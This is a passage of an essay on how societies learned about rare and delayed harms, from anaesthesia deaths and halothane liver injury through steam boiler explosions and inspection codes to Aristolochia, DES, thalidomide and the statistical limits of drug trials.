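| Deaths per million anaesthetics | Before the 1970s | 1970s–80s | 1990s–2000s |
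| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Due solely to anaesthesia | 357 | 52 | 34 |
| Partly due to anaesthesia | 650 | 323 | 143 |
| From any cause around surgery | 10,603 | 4,533 | 1,176 |

The measured improvement depends heavily on which deaths are counted. Beecher and Todd's 1 in 1,560 is 641 per million, close to the early figure for deaths partly due to anaesthesia. Comparing it with the modern figure of 34 would suggest a nineteenfold improvement, but the second row shows a fall of about four and a half times. Doctors also have to judge whether anaesthesia caused a death, and some studies count deaths within 24 hours, others within seven days.

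Patients were also sicker in later decades, which should have pushed death rates up, so the improvement may be larger than it looks. But deaths from all causes fell ninefold, almost as steeply as deaths due solely to anaesthesia. Better infection control, intensive care and surgical technique probably account for much of that decline, and Bainbridge and colleagues could not separate these influences. Most of the fall in the first row also came too early for the Harvard rules to explain it.

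In poorer countries, however, deaths due solely to anaesthesia showed no decline, and deaths partly due to it increased. *Perioperative and anesthesia-related cardiac arrest and mortality rates in Brazil* found 1.75 anaesthesia-related deaths per 10,000 before 1990 and 0.67 afterwards, but the estimates were so uncertain that the difference could be due to chance. Anaesthetics presumably work the same way in rich and poor countries, so the gap between them suggests differences in staff, equipment and care, although poorer hospitals also treat more injuries and advanced disease.

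### Halothane and the liver

Doctors began giving halothane to patients in Britain in 1956 and in the United States in 1958. Unlike ether, it did not burn, and patients tolerated it well. Tests on animals and people had shown no liver damage, and Bunker writes that in its early years halothane appeared to have "an impressive record of safety". Doctors then began to report liver failure in patients after operations.

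An individual anaesthetist would have found this hard to notice. LiverTox, a US government database on drugs that injure the liver, estimates that severe injury follows about 1 in 15,000 first exposures, with jaundice appearing 2 to 14 days after surgery. Someone who gave halothane to 10,000 new patients over a career would have about an even chance of never causing a case. A patient who fell ill would by then be on a ward or at home, and doctors could easily blame an infection or shock during the operation.

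The National Halothane Study, which began in 1963, reviewed 856,000 anaesthetics given in 34 hospitals from 1959 to 1962. Six pathologists examined liver tissue from suspected cases without knowing which anaesthetic the patient had received. According to LiverTox, other illnesses explained all but nine of the 82 cases of massive liver destruction, and seven of those nine had followed halothane. This pointed to a real but very rare harm, roughly one such death per 35,000 uses of halothane. Overall mortality was no higher with halothane than with other anaesthetics, and the study's committee recommended more research but no restriction.

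The overall death rate could never have revealed the problem. About 2% of surgical patients died from all causes, or 200 in 10,000, while an early estimate of liver deaths was perhaps 1 in 10,000. Brown, Mosteller and colleagues, in *Introduction to the Study of Death Rates*, worked out how large a trial would have to be to detect a small difference between two anaesthetics. Let p be the death rate, δ the difference between the two rates and N the number of patients given each drug. Chance makes the observed difference vary with a standard deviation of about √(2p/N). They wanted δ to be six times as large as this, which gives

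N = 72p/δ²

For a death rate of 2% and a difference of 0.1 percentage points, N is 1.44 million, so the trial needs 2.88 million patients. Yet with 10 million American operations a year, that difference would mean 10,000 deaths. The formula also leaves out bias, and they note that many experienced researchers would call such a difference undetectable in a study of any size. The pathologists succeeded because they were looking for one distinctive kind of death.

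Halothane is also an exception to the assumption that every use carries the same risk. The rate of severe injury rises to about 1 in 1,000 after repeated exposure, probably because the liver turns some halothane into a substance that attaches to the body's own proteins and primes the immune system to attack them. If so, the patient is an adaptive object in this one respect, because the first anaesthetic changes how the body responds to the second. A patient who had no trouble the first time may be in more danger the next time.

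Halothane fell out of favour in the United States and Europe in the mid-1990s as doctors moved to newer vapours. It remained in use in developing countries because it was cheap.

### A rare emergency during the operation

Malignant hyperthermia is also rare, but its signs often appear in the operating room. In people with an inherited susceptibility, anaesthetic vapours or the muscle relaxant succinylcholine can set off an uncontrolled reaction in the muscles, with a dangerous rise in body temperature. Hospitals that stock the drug dantrolene can treat it.

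*Malignant hyperthermia when dantrolene is not readily available* examined 92 cases. Of the patients who fell ill between 1985 and 2010, 54.1% died, compared with 29.0% from 2011 onwards. Only eight patients received dantrolene, and all eight survived. Most of the others had to rely on other care, and their death rate also fell, from 55.9% to 36.0%. The numbers are small, and better reporting of milder cases could explain some of the change. But in malignant hyperthermia, unlike halothane hepatitis, staff can stop the vapour and begin treatment while the reaction is still under way.

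An anaesthetist may never have seen a case, so watching the patient helps only if someone has passed on what other hospitals learned. An average failure rate is also misleading, because most patients have almost no risk and a few have a high risk.

### Young children's brains

If anaesthesia slightly impairs a baby's brain, no monitor will show it, and a parent may not notice for years. This worry became prominent in 2003, after researchers found that anaesthetics killed nerve cells in young rodents and affected their later behaviour. In December 2016 the US Food and Drug Administration warned that "repeated or lengthy use" might affect brain development in children under three, or in fetuses during the last three months of pregnancy. *Therapeutic Values of General Anesthetics* explains that the agency had little evidence from studies that followed children forward in time.

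The best evidence on short operations comes from the GAS trial. Between 2007 and 2013 it randomly assigned 722 infants having hernia repairs to either general anaesthesia with sevoflurane, a newer vapour, or regional anaesthesia while awake. The median general anaesthetic lasted 54 minutes. *General anesthesia affecting on developing brain* reports that the two groups had equivalent IQ scores at age five, a result published in 2019, twelve years after the first infants joined. The regional technique failed in 19% of cases and 15% of children dropped out of the follow-up, but neither seems to have distorted the result, according to *General anesthesia in children and long-term neurodevelopmental deficits*. Most of the children were boys, and the trial could not test repeated exposure, the subject of the warning.

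Other studies are less reassuring about behaviour than about intelligence. *Mechanisms of Anesthetic Action and Neurotoxicity* describes the PANDA study, which compared 105 pairs of siblings. In each pair, one sibling had had a single early anaesthetic, and the study found no significant difference in IQ. But *Perioperative management of infant inguinal hernia surgery* describes a meta-analysis in which parents reported more behaviour problems after a brief or single exposure, though intelligence tests showed no link.

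The Japanese study *Association between general anesthesia in early childhood and neurodevelopment* found more developmental delay in children who had received an anaesthetic before their first birthday. At 18 months, their odds of a delay in large movements such as walking were 3.5 times those of other children. Most of the differences were no longer apparent after age three. Babies who need surgery often have illnesses that can themselves slow development, and statistical adjustment may not remove that effect. One short anaesthetic probably does not lower intelligence much, but whether long or repeated ones do is still an open question.

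### One technology, several kinds of feedback

Anaesthesia meets the conditions for learning from experience very well where the danger is a blocked airway, too little oxygen or an overdose. The anaesthetist sees the trouble quickly and can often reverse it, and a mistake puts only one patient at risk. Doctors also know roughly which doses and patients they have experience with. The drugs change little over time, though commercial halothane contained traces of by-products until manufacturers largely removed them in early 1965. The hospitals in the National Halothane Study had therefore used a slightly different product from the one on sale when its results came out.

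The feedback condition fails for liver damage and possible harm to the developing brain. Turning off the vapour does not help a patient who becomes jaundiced a week later. Each injury still affects only one patient, but a widely used drug with a hidden fault can injure many people before anyone connects the cases. Anaesthetists needed shared records and large studies to find these harms, as drug makers and regulators did for other medicines.

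A complete theory of unconsciousness would probably not have helped with halothane either, because the drug injures the liver through a chemical process separate from its action on the brain. Doctors could manage without knowing why halothane worked, but they could learn very little from its good record in the operating room about what happened to patients the following week.

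## Steam boilers: explosions, inspection and a written code

Boiler explosions were obvious, unlike the liver damage from halothane that doctors later overlooked. But engineers still took most of the nineteenth century to learn how to prevent them, because the blast often destroyed the evidence of its cause and several unrelated faults could cause an explosion.

The basic mechanics are simple. Imagine cutting a cylindrical boiler in half lengthwise. Steam at pressure P pushes the halves apart over an area 2rL, where r is the radius and L the length. Two strips of metal, each of thickness t, hold the halves together over an area 2tL. The stress in the metal, called hoop stress, is therefore

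P × 2rL ÷ 2tL = Pr/t

For a boiler 42 inches across, made of quarter-inch plate and working at 110 pounds per square inch (psi), this gives a stress of 110 × 21 ÷ 0.25, or 9,240 psi. Good wrought iron breaks at roughly 50,000 psi, more than five times that stress, but rivet holes weaken the plate, and if corrosion eats away half its thickness, the stress doubles. Scale, the crust that hard water leaves behind, keeps the water from cooling the metal, which then overheats and loses strength. The metal also overheats when the water level drops and leaves it bare above the fire. An early builder might calculate the pressure a new boiler should withstand, but had little idea how strong it still was after two years on a riverboat.

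The water in a working boiler is far above its normal boiling point, so when the shell tears, part of the water turns to steam at once. Exploded boilers have travelled half a mile or more, according to Fitch's *Some Distinctive Features of Steam Boiler Underwriting*, a paper for insurers from about 1916.

### Watt's objection

James Watt kept his engines at 5 to 15 psi. Higher pressure would have made them more powerful and cheaper to run, but he thought the danger of explosion unacceptable. Nancy Leveson (1994), in *High-pressure steam engines and computer software*, tells the story as a warning to programmers. Watt's patent expired in 1800, and Oliver Evans in the United States and Richard Trevithick in England soon built high-pressure engines. One exploded at Greenwich in September 1803. The boy who knew how to work the engine had gone off to catch eels, and a labourer stopped it without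 releasing the safety valve, according to the historian Richard Hills, quoted by Yodaiken (2005) in *Why programs fail and get hacked*.

Trevithick complained that Watt and his partner, who had low-pressure engines to sell, were exaggerating the accident. High pressure was also not obviously more dangerous in practice. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) cites a congressional report of 1832 which found that low-pressure boilers, mostly on eastern American boats, had injured more people than high-pressure ones. That finding does not settle which kind was safer without the number of boats using each.

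Public alarm pushed makers to add safety valves, which release steam at a set pressure, and plugs of soft metal that melt if the boiler gets too hot, but explosions kept increasing. Leveson blames poor understanding of what happened inside boilers, and also designers who wrongly assumed that operators would be careful. Operators had little training and could get more work out of an engine by overriding the valve.

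### Experiments and steamboat laws

Around 1817 Philadelphia's city council asked a panel to investigate boiler explosions. Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion* recounts that the panel could not decide what caused them but recommended two safety valves, one of them locked, and a pressure test for every boiler, like the tests gunmakers ran on barrels. The state legislature ignored the recommendations.

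In 1830 an explosion on the steamboat Helen McGregor killed about 60 people near Memphis. The Treasury then paid the Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society for the mechanical arts, to run experiments, which lasted from 1831 to 1836 and included blowing up boilers in a quarry. The team disproved a popular theory that water in an overheated boiler split into hydrogen and oxygen and the hydrogen exploded. They also showed that a boiler could burst without any sudden rise in pressure. Many people had believed that injecting water into very hot steam caused a violent surge in pressure, but the team found that it lowered the pressure.

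This was good science, but it reached few of the people who ran boilers. The Franklin Institute published its first report of experiments in 1836, and Langlois and colleagues say only 500 separate copies were printed. A government summary in 1849 had a print run of 10,000. In 1872 a trade magazine was still refuting the idea that electricity caused explosions, in an article listed in the online collection *Boiler Explosions*.

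Congress passed its first steamboat safety law in 1838, the year the Moselle blew up near Cincinnati and killed 151 people. The law required inspections but gave no criteria for them. The inspector's only pay for the job was $5 a visit from the boat's owner, and many inspections were perfunctory or fraudulent.

The U.S. Congress replaced this system for passenger boats in August 1852. The new law made the 42-inch boiler in the example above its standard, and inspectors had to rate other high-pressure boilers by their strength compared with it. By the hoop-stress formula, a 48-inch boiler of the same plate could work at only about 96 psi. Inspectors, whom the government now paid, also had to:

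- test each boiler every year with cold water at one and a half times its working pressure
- reject new boilers unless the iron plates carried a stamp giving their maker and quality
- make sure that pumps could keep the water at least four inches above the flues, even when the boat was standing still
- examine and license engineers

Anyone who deliberately overloaded a safety valve faced a $200 fine and up to 18 months in prison.

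In the water test, a weak boiler usually leaks or splits without hurting anyone, because water hardly compresses and so stores little energy. Passing the test also shows that a boiler can hold more than its working pressure, at least on the day of the test, which no number of uneventful voyages could show.

Langlois and colleagues estimated yearly rates of explosions and deaths on the western rivers for each mile a passenger or crew member travelled. The figures below are averages of those rates.

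| Per billion person-miles | Explosions | Deaths from explosions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1825–29 | 44 | 238 |
| 1848–52 | 8.2 | 105 |
| 1853–60 | 2.3 | 28 |

The explosion rate had fallen by about four-fifths before the 1852 law took effect, and the remaining rate then fell by almost three-quarters. In a statistical model that accounts for the existing trend, the 1852 law is associated with a drop of about 65% in explosions per mile, while the 1838 law had no detectable effect.

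The number of explosions on the western rivers rose from about 4 in 1825 to 16 in 1852, but traffic grew fortyfold. Explosions therefore became rarer relative to traffic, though people at the time did not see it that way. One correspondent of Scientific American remembered disasters as "constantly on the increase" until the law of 1852.

These figures are rough. The mileage is an estimate, and eight years is a short time to judge a law. The Commissioner of Patents put the national death toll for 1816 to 1848 at 2,562, while a later historian put it at about 3,270. The model also cannot fully separate the effect of the law from that of equipment that spread at about the same time. The most important such equipment was the "doctor", a feed pump with its own engine. Older pumps ran off the main shaft and stopped when the boat did, so the water level in the boiler fell while the fire kept burning,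 and most explosions happened at or near docks.

### Insurers who inspected

The 1852 law did not cover locomotives or factory boilers, and it did not end steamboat disasters. In April 1865 a boiler explosion destroyed the Sultana on the Mississippi, killing well over a thousand people, most of them Union soldiers on their way home from Confederate prisons.

In Britain, owners of steam engines had by then begun to organize their own inspections. An association founded in Manchester in 1855 inspected boilers without insuring them, and in 1859 a company began offering insurance along with inspection. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company brought this combination to the United States in 1866. Fitch reports that about half of the premium paid for inspection, and insurers learned that spending less on inspection could cost them more in claims. Insurers might have to pay if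 a bad boiler they had passed exploded, unlike inspectors under the 1838 law, who lost nothing by passing one.

In November 1889 the inspectors visited 9,204 boilers, reported 681 dangerous defects and condemned 36 boilers, according to Hartford Steam Boiler's *The Locomotive*. In 1915 they found 1,489 overloaded safety valves. Congress had made it a crime to overload a safety valve on a passenger steamboat more than sixty years earlier.

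But the number of explosions recorded nationally kept rising. Scientific American's *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere* reported that Hartford counted 170 explosions in 1880, which killed 259 people. In 1897 Hartford counted 365 explosions. Industry was growing fast, and nobody can calculate an explosion rate without knowing how many boilers were in use. Hartford could also count only the accidents it heard about, and it sometimes heard too late to list them in the right month.

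Even the most diligent inspection had limits. American Machinist described a well-kept boiler that blew up at its usual 90 psi. The explosion killed Patrick Shields, a Hartford inspector who had been in the room for no more than five minutes.

On 20 March 1905 a boiler exploded at the Grover shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts. Part of the building collapsed and caught fire, killing 58 people and injuring 117. Hartford had insured and inspected the boiler since it was built in 1891. The company's inspector had examined the inside of the boiler in December and found no defects, and it had apparently stood idle until the day before the explosion.

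Hartford's account, which a railway forum reprinted as *The Brockton Boiler Explosion* (2010), attributes the explosion to a crack in a lap joint, where the edge of one plate overlaps another. Such cracks start on the hidden surface between the plates and can run deep along the joint without leaking. Hartford had an interest in calling the crack undetectable, but two state inspectors also told the inquest that it was. The district attorney said the person morally responsible was whoever had devised that type of boiler.

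### Writing the rules down

Massachusetts passed a boiler law in 1907 over manufacturers' protests about "needless government interference" (J.F. Ahern, *History of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers Boiler and Pressure Vessel*, 2015). A five-man state board published detailed rules in 1908, according to the *Engineering History* of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME). ASME formed its own committee in 1911 because boiler makers selling in many states needed one set of rules. The first edition of its code, 114 small pages long, is dated 1914 but came out in 1915. Eventually, 49 of the 50 states wrote at least parts of it into law.

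A code like this takes the place of a theory because builders can follow it without an explanation of why boilers burst. It specifies the quality of the metal, the form of the joints, the size of the safety valves and the tests a boiler must pass. ASME's first edition also set a safety factor of five, so a new boiler's calculated bursting pressure had to be five times its working pressure. Most of that margin allows for things the designer does not know about, such as a flaw in the plate or a careless fireman.

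The rules also make experience with some boilers a better guide to others. Boilers built to the same rules are much more alike than boilers whose builders each choose their own iron and rivets. A record of safe operation is therefore stronger evidence that the next boiler will be safe, and a fault in one is a warning about the rest. Limits on pressure keep owners from running a boiler beyond the range that this experience covers. To use a new material, a manufacturer needs a supplementary rule, which ASME calls a Code Case. By 2001 the code was over 16,000 pages long.

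The code could prevent explosions even if the explanation behind it was wrong. It banned lengthwise lap joints on large boilers, and Farm Collector says this was because cracks in them grew slowly and out of sight. Jim Templin, a steam enthusiast writing on the forum that reprinted Hartford's account, thinks the joint design was not at fault. He blames the older practice of punching rivet holes, which hardened the metal around them. If he is right, the ban still worked, because builders who had switched to the newer joint had also mostly stopped punching holes in the old way. But a code can prevent a failure without a correct explanation only if someone has already seen that kind of failure.

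### What did most to cut explosions

Thermodynamics probably contributed least to boiler safety. Engineers used it to improve the engine, while the boiler, the part that exploded, lagged behind. Scientific knowledge of boilers helped more, and Langlois and colleagues suggest that government research may have mattered more than regulation, but their own results point the other way. If the 10,000 copies of the 1849 report had made the difference, explosions should have dropped around 1850. Langlois and colleagues found no significant break until after 1852, and they attribute it largely to the water tests.

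A comparison between countries also favours inspection and enforced standards. Leveson reports 14 deaths from boiler explosions in Britain in 1905 and 383 in the United States, which had only about twice Britain's population. British and American engineers could read the same books on heat and metals. The Brockton explosion accounts for 58 of the American deaths, so it does not explain the gap by itself. Fitch attributed part of the gap to the American spirit of "hustle". Deaths per boiler would be a fairer comparison, but the number of boilers in each country would have to differ enormously to account for a ratio of 27 to 1.

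Better materials and workmanship also account for much of the improvement. Most of the early gains on the rivers came before effective inspection, from mechanics who machined parts more accurately and replaced cast-iron boiler ends with wrought iron. Later, metallurgists and X-rays made it possible to find cracks like the one at Brockton. American authorities attributed only one death in 2000 to faulty design or fabrication, and blamed most accidents on operators and poor maintenance, according to Bulk Transporter's *Boiler, Pressure Vessel Accidents Post Increase*. Electric motors had replaced many factory steam engines by then, so the code does not account for the whole decline since 1905.

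### Leveson's lessons, and the complaint that codes come late

Leveson thought programmers, like early boiler makers, had powerful machines but little tested knowledge of how to make them safe. She advised keeping things simple and adding complexity slowly. She praised a Canadian nuclear shutdown system with about 6,000 lines of plain code, and contrasted it with a British one that had 100,000 lines and combined shutdown with ordinary control. She criticized the makers of the Therac-25 for removing the hardware interlocks used in earlier machines. They restored hardware protection only after patients had died.

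Leveson also argued that software needed a scientific foundation, as high-pressure steam had. The history of boilers supports her call for caution more than her call for science, since inspectors reduced explosions while engineers were still arguing about the cause. But they could do so because they could test a boiler's strength with a pump and a gauge. Leveson pointed out that many software methods rested on untested assumptions. Aircraft makers had several teams write the same program and took a vote among the versions, assuming that they would fail independently, but experiments cast doubt on that assumption.

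She was also wary of written standards. A code is corrected only after accidents, which makes it a very slow way to learn. The companies it will bind may help write it, and may then feel no duty to do more than it requires. ASME's code could easily have had this problem, since Edward Meier, the ASME president who proposed it, also ran a boiler company.

Slow learning doesn't fully explain the delay, because people knew of a precaution, or at least of the danger, well before lawmakers acted. Philadelphia's panel had asked for pressure tests and a locked safety valve some 35 years before Congress acted, and more than 2,500 people died in steamboat explosions in the meantime. Hartford called lap-joint cracks "well-known sources of danger" in the same article that reported the Brockton deaths. Americans could keep learning from accidents because even the Sultana explosion killed only the people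 on board. Leveson warned that computers were starting to control systems in which a few accidents, or even one, might be too many.

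## Medicines with delayed harm, and what trials and reporting systems added

A boiler explosion is obvious without statistics, but harm from a medicine can go unnoticed for centuries if it comes late and looks like an ordinary illness. Healers in Europe and Asia have used *Aristolochia*, a genus of plants that includes birthwort, for some 2,500 years to treat gout, snakebite and the pains of childbirth. Doctors identified the kidney disease it causes only in the early 1990s.

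### The slimming clinic in Brussels

Two young women in Brussels developed rapid kidney scarring after following the same slimming regimen, which included Chinese herbs. Vanherweghem, Tielemans and colleagues then surveyed the city's kidney units and found seven more women under 50 whose kidneys had failed or nearly failed, all from the same clinic (*Rapidly progressive interstitial renal fibrosis in young women*, 1993). By January 1994 doctors had registered 71 cases, and 35 of these patients depended on dialysis or a transplant. Most patients kept getting worse after they stopped taking the herbs, according to Vanherweghem (1994). The Belgian total later reached at least 100.

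The clinic had prescribed *Stephania tetrandra*, but the powder that arrived contained *Aristolochia fangchi*. IARC's *Plants Containing Aristolochic Acid* (2012), a review by the World Health Organization's cancer agency, explains that this can easily happen because traders sell both plants under the name Fang Ji and traditional practice treats some such herbs as interchangeable.

The poison, aristolochic acid, also causes cancer. Belgian surgeons removed kidneys and ureters, the tubes leading to the bladder, from 39 of the patients as a precaution, and pathologists found urinary tract cancers in 18 of them. Eight of the 24 patients who had taken less than 200 g of the herb had cancer, compared with ten of the 15 who had taken more. There was no control group, but IARC's experts concluded that the herb was the cause because so many cancers in women of that age would otherwise be very hard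 to explain.

Later evidence comes from tumours. Aristolochic acid damages DNA in an unusual pattern that geneticists can recognize decades after exposure. *Geographic variation of mutagenic exposures in kidney cancer genomes* (2024) reports the pattern in 45 of 64 kidney tumours from Romania and 16 of 69 from Serbia. Many of these patients probably never took birthwort as a medicine, since it grows as a weed in wheat fields near the Danube and its seeds can get into flour.

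The evidence on liver cancer is weaker. Researchers found the pattern in 76 of 98 Taiwanese patients but in only 2.7% of Japanese patients, and *Unveiling correlations between aristolochic acids and liver cancer* argues that the pattern alone does not prove that the acid started the tumours. A meta-analysis cited in *Aristolochic Acid and Hepatocellular Carcinoma* found that the odds of liver cancer were only about 15% higher after exposure. Something else, such as hepatitis infection, could easily explain a difference that small.

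Doctors may eventually be able to find the damage before a tumour forms. Nguyen, Boot and colleagues (2026), in *Non-invasive detection of mutagenic exposure to aristolochic acid using ultra-deep sequencing*, found the pattern in blood and urine. However, they studied only 12 patients, all of whom already had cancer.

### Why centuries of use did not reveal the harm

In the 1750s a gout remedy called Portland's Powders became fashionable in Britain. It contained birthwort and closely resembled recipes from late antiquity. Patients took it daily for a year, then every other day for a second year. Tomlinson, Fernandes and Grollman (2020) estimate in *Aristolochia Herbs and Iatrogenic Disease* that the full course contained about 365 mg of aristolochic acid. They estimate that the Belgian women with chronic kidney failure had taken about 281 mg on average, and those whose kidneys failed completely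 about 392 mg.

Some doctors noticed that patients were dying. William Cadogan wrote that he had watched between fifty and sixty users who seemed cured of gout, and that all had died in less than six years. William Cullen knew of nine or ten who had finished the course. All began to swell with fluid within a year of stopping and died within about three years.

These were good observations, and they helped to put the powders out of fashion, but they did not show that the plant caused the harm. Swelling of this kind also occurs in heart and liver disease. Nobody had counted deaths among similar gout patients who never took the powders, so a defender could say that the patients had already been old or ill. The timing also misled people, because the gout attacks stopped during treatment and the swelling began after it, when patients and doctors were more likely to blame something recent. Any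 cancers would have taken 20 to 40 years to appear.

Even Cullen thought birthwort could be useful in small amounts for other illnesses. Another Edinburgh physician, John Gardiner, drew the opposite lesson from the same history, arguing that the remedy had come back into use so often because it worked, and that careless use had caused the deaths.

Gardiner was probably right that patients came back to it because it relieved their gout. People can keep using a remedy for centuries because they see its benefits at once. But if nobody follows patients for more than a few months, 2,500 years of use provide no evidence about what happens to them after five years. Tomlinson and colleagues criticize the World Health Organization for accepting long and apparently safe use as a sign of safety.

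Stronger warnings existed by the time the Brussels clinic started its regimen. In 1982 experiments that IARC reviews, 13 of 18 male rats given a high dose of the poison for three months had stomach cancers at six months, compared with none of ten untreated rats. But a doctor who had read about those rats still would not have known that the powder labelled as *Stephania* contained the same poison.

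### Diethylstilbestrol: no benefit in 1953, a cancer in 1971

Diethylstilbestrol (DES), first made in 1938, was an artificial oestrogen taken by mouth. Unlike *Aristolochia*, it came with a modern scientific theory. In 1940s Boston, Olive and George Smith believed that many pregnancies failed because of a hormone shortage that DES could correct. The theory was wrong, and according to *Diethylstilbestrol (DES) Pregnancy Treatment* (Herbst, 2015), the laboratory test behind it later turned out not to measure the hormone.

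The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved DES for preventing miscarriage in 1947. In 1951 it judged the drug safe in pregnancy and stopped asking manufacturers for applications (Institute of Medicine, *DES Case Study*, 1994). A 1957 advertisement, which Hoover showed in a 2011 talk to the National Cancer Advisory Board, recommended the drug for "ALL pregnancies" and cited 96% live births among 1,200 patients. That figure means little without a comparison group, because most pregnancies that reach a doctor's care end in a live birth anyway.

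William Dieckmann and his colleagues at the University of Chicago had already compared DES with a placebo, giving 840 pregnant women DES on the Smiths' schedule and 806 others an identical-looking tablet. The women did not know that they were in an experiment, which later led to a lawsuit. The resulting paper, *Does the Administration of Diethylstilbestrol during Pregnancy have Therapeutic Value?* (Dieckmann and colleagues, 1953), found that DES did not reduce miscarriages, premature births or deaths of babies around birth. In the discussion printed with the paper, one of the Smiths admitted, "We also wish we had given a placebo to our controls."

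The trial's published results were worse for DES than Dieckmann concluded. *Dangers of diethylstilboestrol* (1978) reanalysed them and found significantly more miscarriages, premature births and newborn deaths among the women who took it. Differences that large would occur by chance between 1% and 4% of the time. Because the trial compared many outcomes, it is better evidence that DES did not help than that it harmed these pregnancies. Three smaller controlled trials in the 1950s also found no benefit.

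Prescriptions fell but didn't stop. Doctors who believed in DES could point out that Dieckmann had tested it mostly on healthy women, while the Smiths had treated women with bleeding or earlier miscarriages. American law did not yet require drugs to work. About 25,000 pregnant women a year still received DES between 1960 and 1970, according to *Revisiting Estrogen for the Treatment of Endocrine-Resistant Breast Cancer*. Estimates of the American total run from 2 to 4 million.

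In the late 1960s doctors in Boston saw eight young women with clear-cell adenocarcinoma of the vagina, a cancer that was rare even in old age. Arthur Herbst and two colleagues compared each patient with four other young women in a case-control study, in which researchers start with people who have a disease and look back for what sets them apart. Seven of the eight patients' mothers had taken DES in pregnancy, and none of the 32 other mothers had.

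Eight patients may seem too few to prove anything. But suppose DES had nothing to do with the cancer. In a group of five women with one exposed daughter, the exposed one would then be the patient one time in five. The chance of this happening in all seven groups is

(1/5)^7 = 1/78,125

The FDA told doctors later in 1971 not to give DES to pregnant women.

### The rare harm was easier to find than the common ones

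The cancer affects about one exposed daughter in 1,000. Other injuries were far more common, but doctors established them later. *Adverse Health Outcomes in Women Exposed In Utero to Diethylstilbestrol* (Hoover, Hyer and colleagues, 2011) combined records of 4,653 exposed daughters and 1,927 unexposed women. The table gives its estimates of the share affected by age 45, or by age 55 for the cancers.

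| Outcome | Exposed | Unexposed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clear-cell cancer | 0.1% | no cases |
| Infertility | 33.3% | 15.5% |
| Premature delivery, among women who gave birth | 53.3% | 17.8% |
| Ectopic pregnancy, among women who became pregnant | 14.6% | 2.9% |
| Breast cancer at 40 or older | 3.9% | 2.2% |

DES caused about one clear-cell cancer and about 178 cases of infertility for every 1,000 exposed daughters. The cancer was easier to trace to the drug because it had almost no other cause. Hoover and colleagues counted four cases, compared with 0.1 expected from national rates, so nearly every case was attributable to DES.

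Infertility has many causes. If 3% of all young women had been exposed, then at the rates in the table, only about 6% of infertile women would have been exposed. A doctor who questioned eight infertile women would most likely have found none who had been exposed. Nearly half of the exposed infertile women would have been infertile anyway. Only a comparison of large groups could reveal the difference.

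Dieckmann's trial, by contrast, was too small to reliably detect a rare cancer. It produced about 400 exposed daughters, so at a risk of 1 in 1,000 the expected number of clear-cell cancers was 0.4. Even if researchers had followed every daughter for decades, they would have had about a two-in-three chance of seeing no case. But the trial had a comparison group and written records of who took what, and more than half a century later Hoover and colleagues included its daughters in their study of the common harms.

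### What changed after thalidomide

A West German company began selling thalidomide as a sedative in 1957, and many women took it for nausea in early pregnancy. It injured about 10,000 babies worldwide, many of them born with very short or missing limbs. Like DES, the drug harmed the child rather than the mother, but the limb defects were visible at birth and extremely rare without the drug. Doctors in Germany and Australia identified the cause in 1961, about four years after sales began, and the company withdrew the drug that November. In the United States, the FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey had refused to approve it without better evidence of safety.

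In October 1962 the US Congress passed a law requiring the FDA to approve a drug before a company could sell it. Until then, a company had to submit evidence of safety and could start selling if the FDA did not object in time. The new law also required companies to show by "adequate and well-controlled investigations" that a drug worked, obtain consent from most trial subjects, and report harmful effects after approval.

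Requiring proof of effectiveness would not have kept thalidomide off the market, because thalidomide was an effective sedative. It would have been the right test for DES, since a drug that does nothing is not worth any risk. But the FDA had thousands of older drugs to re-examine, and that review did not begin until 1966.

In practice, a well-controlled investigation came to mean a randomized trial, a method British researchers had used in the 1940s to test streptomycin against tuberculosis. Researchers let chance decide who gets the drug and who gets a placebo or the usual treatment. With enough patients, the two groups are alike on average in age, illness and everything else, including unknown causes of disease. Any large difference between them later is probably due to the drug. Researchers don't need to know how the drug works, so a randomized trial is about the best substitute for a theory.

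FDA rules of 1963 divided testing into three phases. In phase 1, a few dozen people, usually healthy volunteers, take the drug so that researchers can find a tolerable dose. Phase 2 tests it on up to a few hundred patients with the disease, and phase 3 on several hundred to several thousand. A drug moves to the next, larger phase only after the previous one has gone reasonably well, much as regulators let an aircraft fleet grow in steps.

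Governments also began collecting doctors' reports of suspected reactions to drugs already on sale. The Netherlands, Britain and Denmark were the first to do this, in the 1960s, according to *Pharmacists' Experiences on Adverse Drug Reactions in Saudi Arabia*. The World Health Organization set up an international programme to pool the reports. This monitoring after approval is called pharmacovigilance. If a serious problem emerges, the regulator can require a warning, restrict who may take the drug or have it withdrawn.

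### What a trial of 3,000 people cannot see

By the rule of three, if 3,000 people take a drug and none suffers a particular injury, the rate of that injury is probably below 1 in 1,000. The table shows how often a trial of this size would miss an injury completely and how many people the drug would injure if a million took it.

| True rate of injury | Expected cases among 3,000 | Chance of seeing none | Cases per million users |
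| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3 | 5% | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.3 | 74% | 100 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.03 | 97% | 10 |

The limit is weaker for most trials. If half of the 3,000 people receive a placebo, only 1,500 take the drug, and the limit rises to 1 in 500. According to the medical news site MDedge, the trials the FDA mainly relies on for an approval usually have fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less. Cancer drugs and some others can receive accelerated approval on early signs of benefit, such as a shrinking tumour. For accelerated approvals from 2009 to 2018, *Comparison of Duration of Postapproval vs Pivotal Trials for Therapeutic Agents* gives a median of 164 patients. If all 164 took the drug without a particular injury, the true rate of that injury could still be almost 2%.

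The rule also assumes that researchers would recognize an injury caused by the drug. Suppose 1% of patients would have a heart attack during a trial without the drug, and the drug raises this to 1.2%. With 1,500 patients in each group, there would be about 18 heart attacks with the drug and 15 without it, a difference that chance could easily produce. If ten million patients took the drug, the same increase would mean 20,000 extra heart attacks.

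The painkiller rofecoxib went on sale as Vioxx in 1999. Its maker withdrew it in 2004, after a long trial found about twice as many heart attacks and strokes among patients taking it as among those taking a placebo. Millions of people had used it by then, but an individual doctor could not tell which heart attacks it had caused.

### How often problems appear after approval, and how late

Nicholas Downing and colleagues (2017) followed the 222 new medicines that the FDA approved between 2001 and 2010. Fricker, reporting for the medical news site ecancer, lists 123 later safety events:

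- three withdrawals
- 61 boxed warnings, the most prominent kind on an American drug label
- 59 safety announcements

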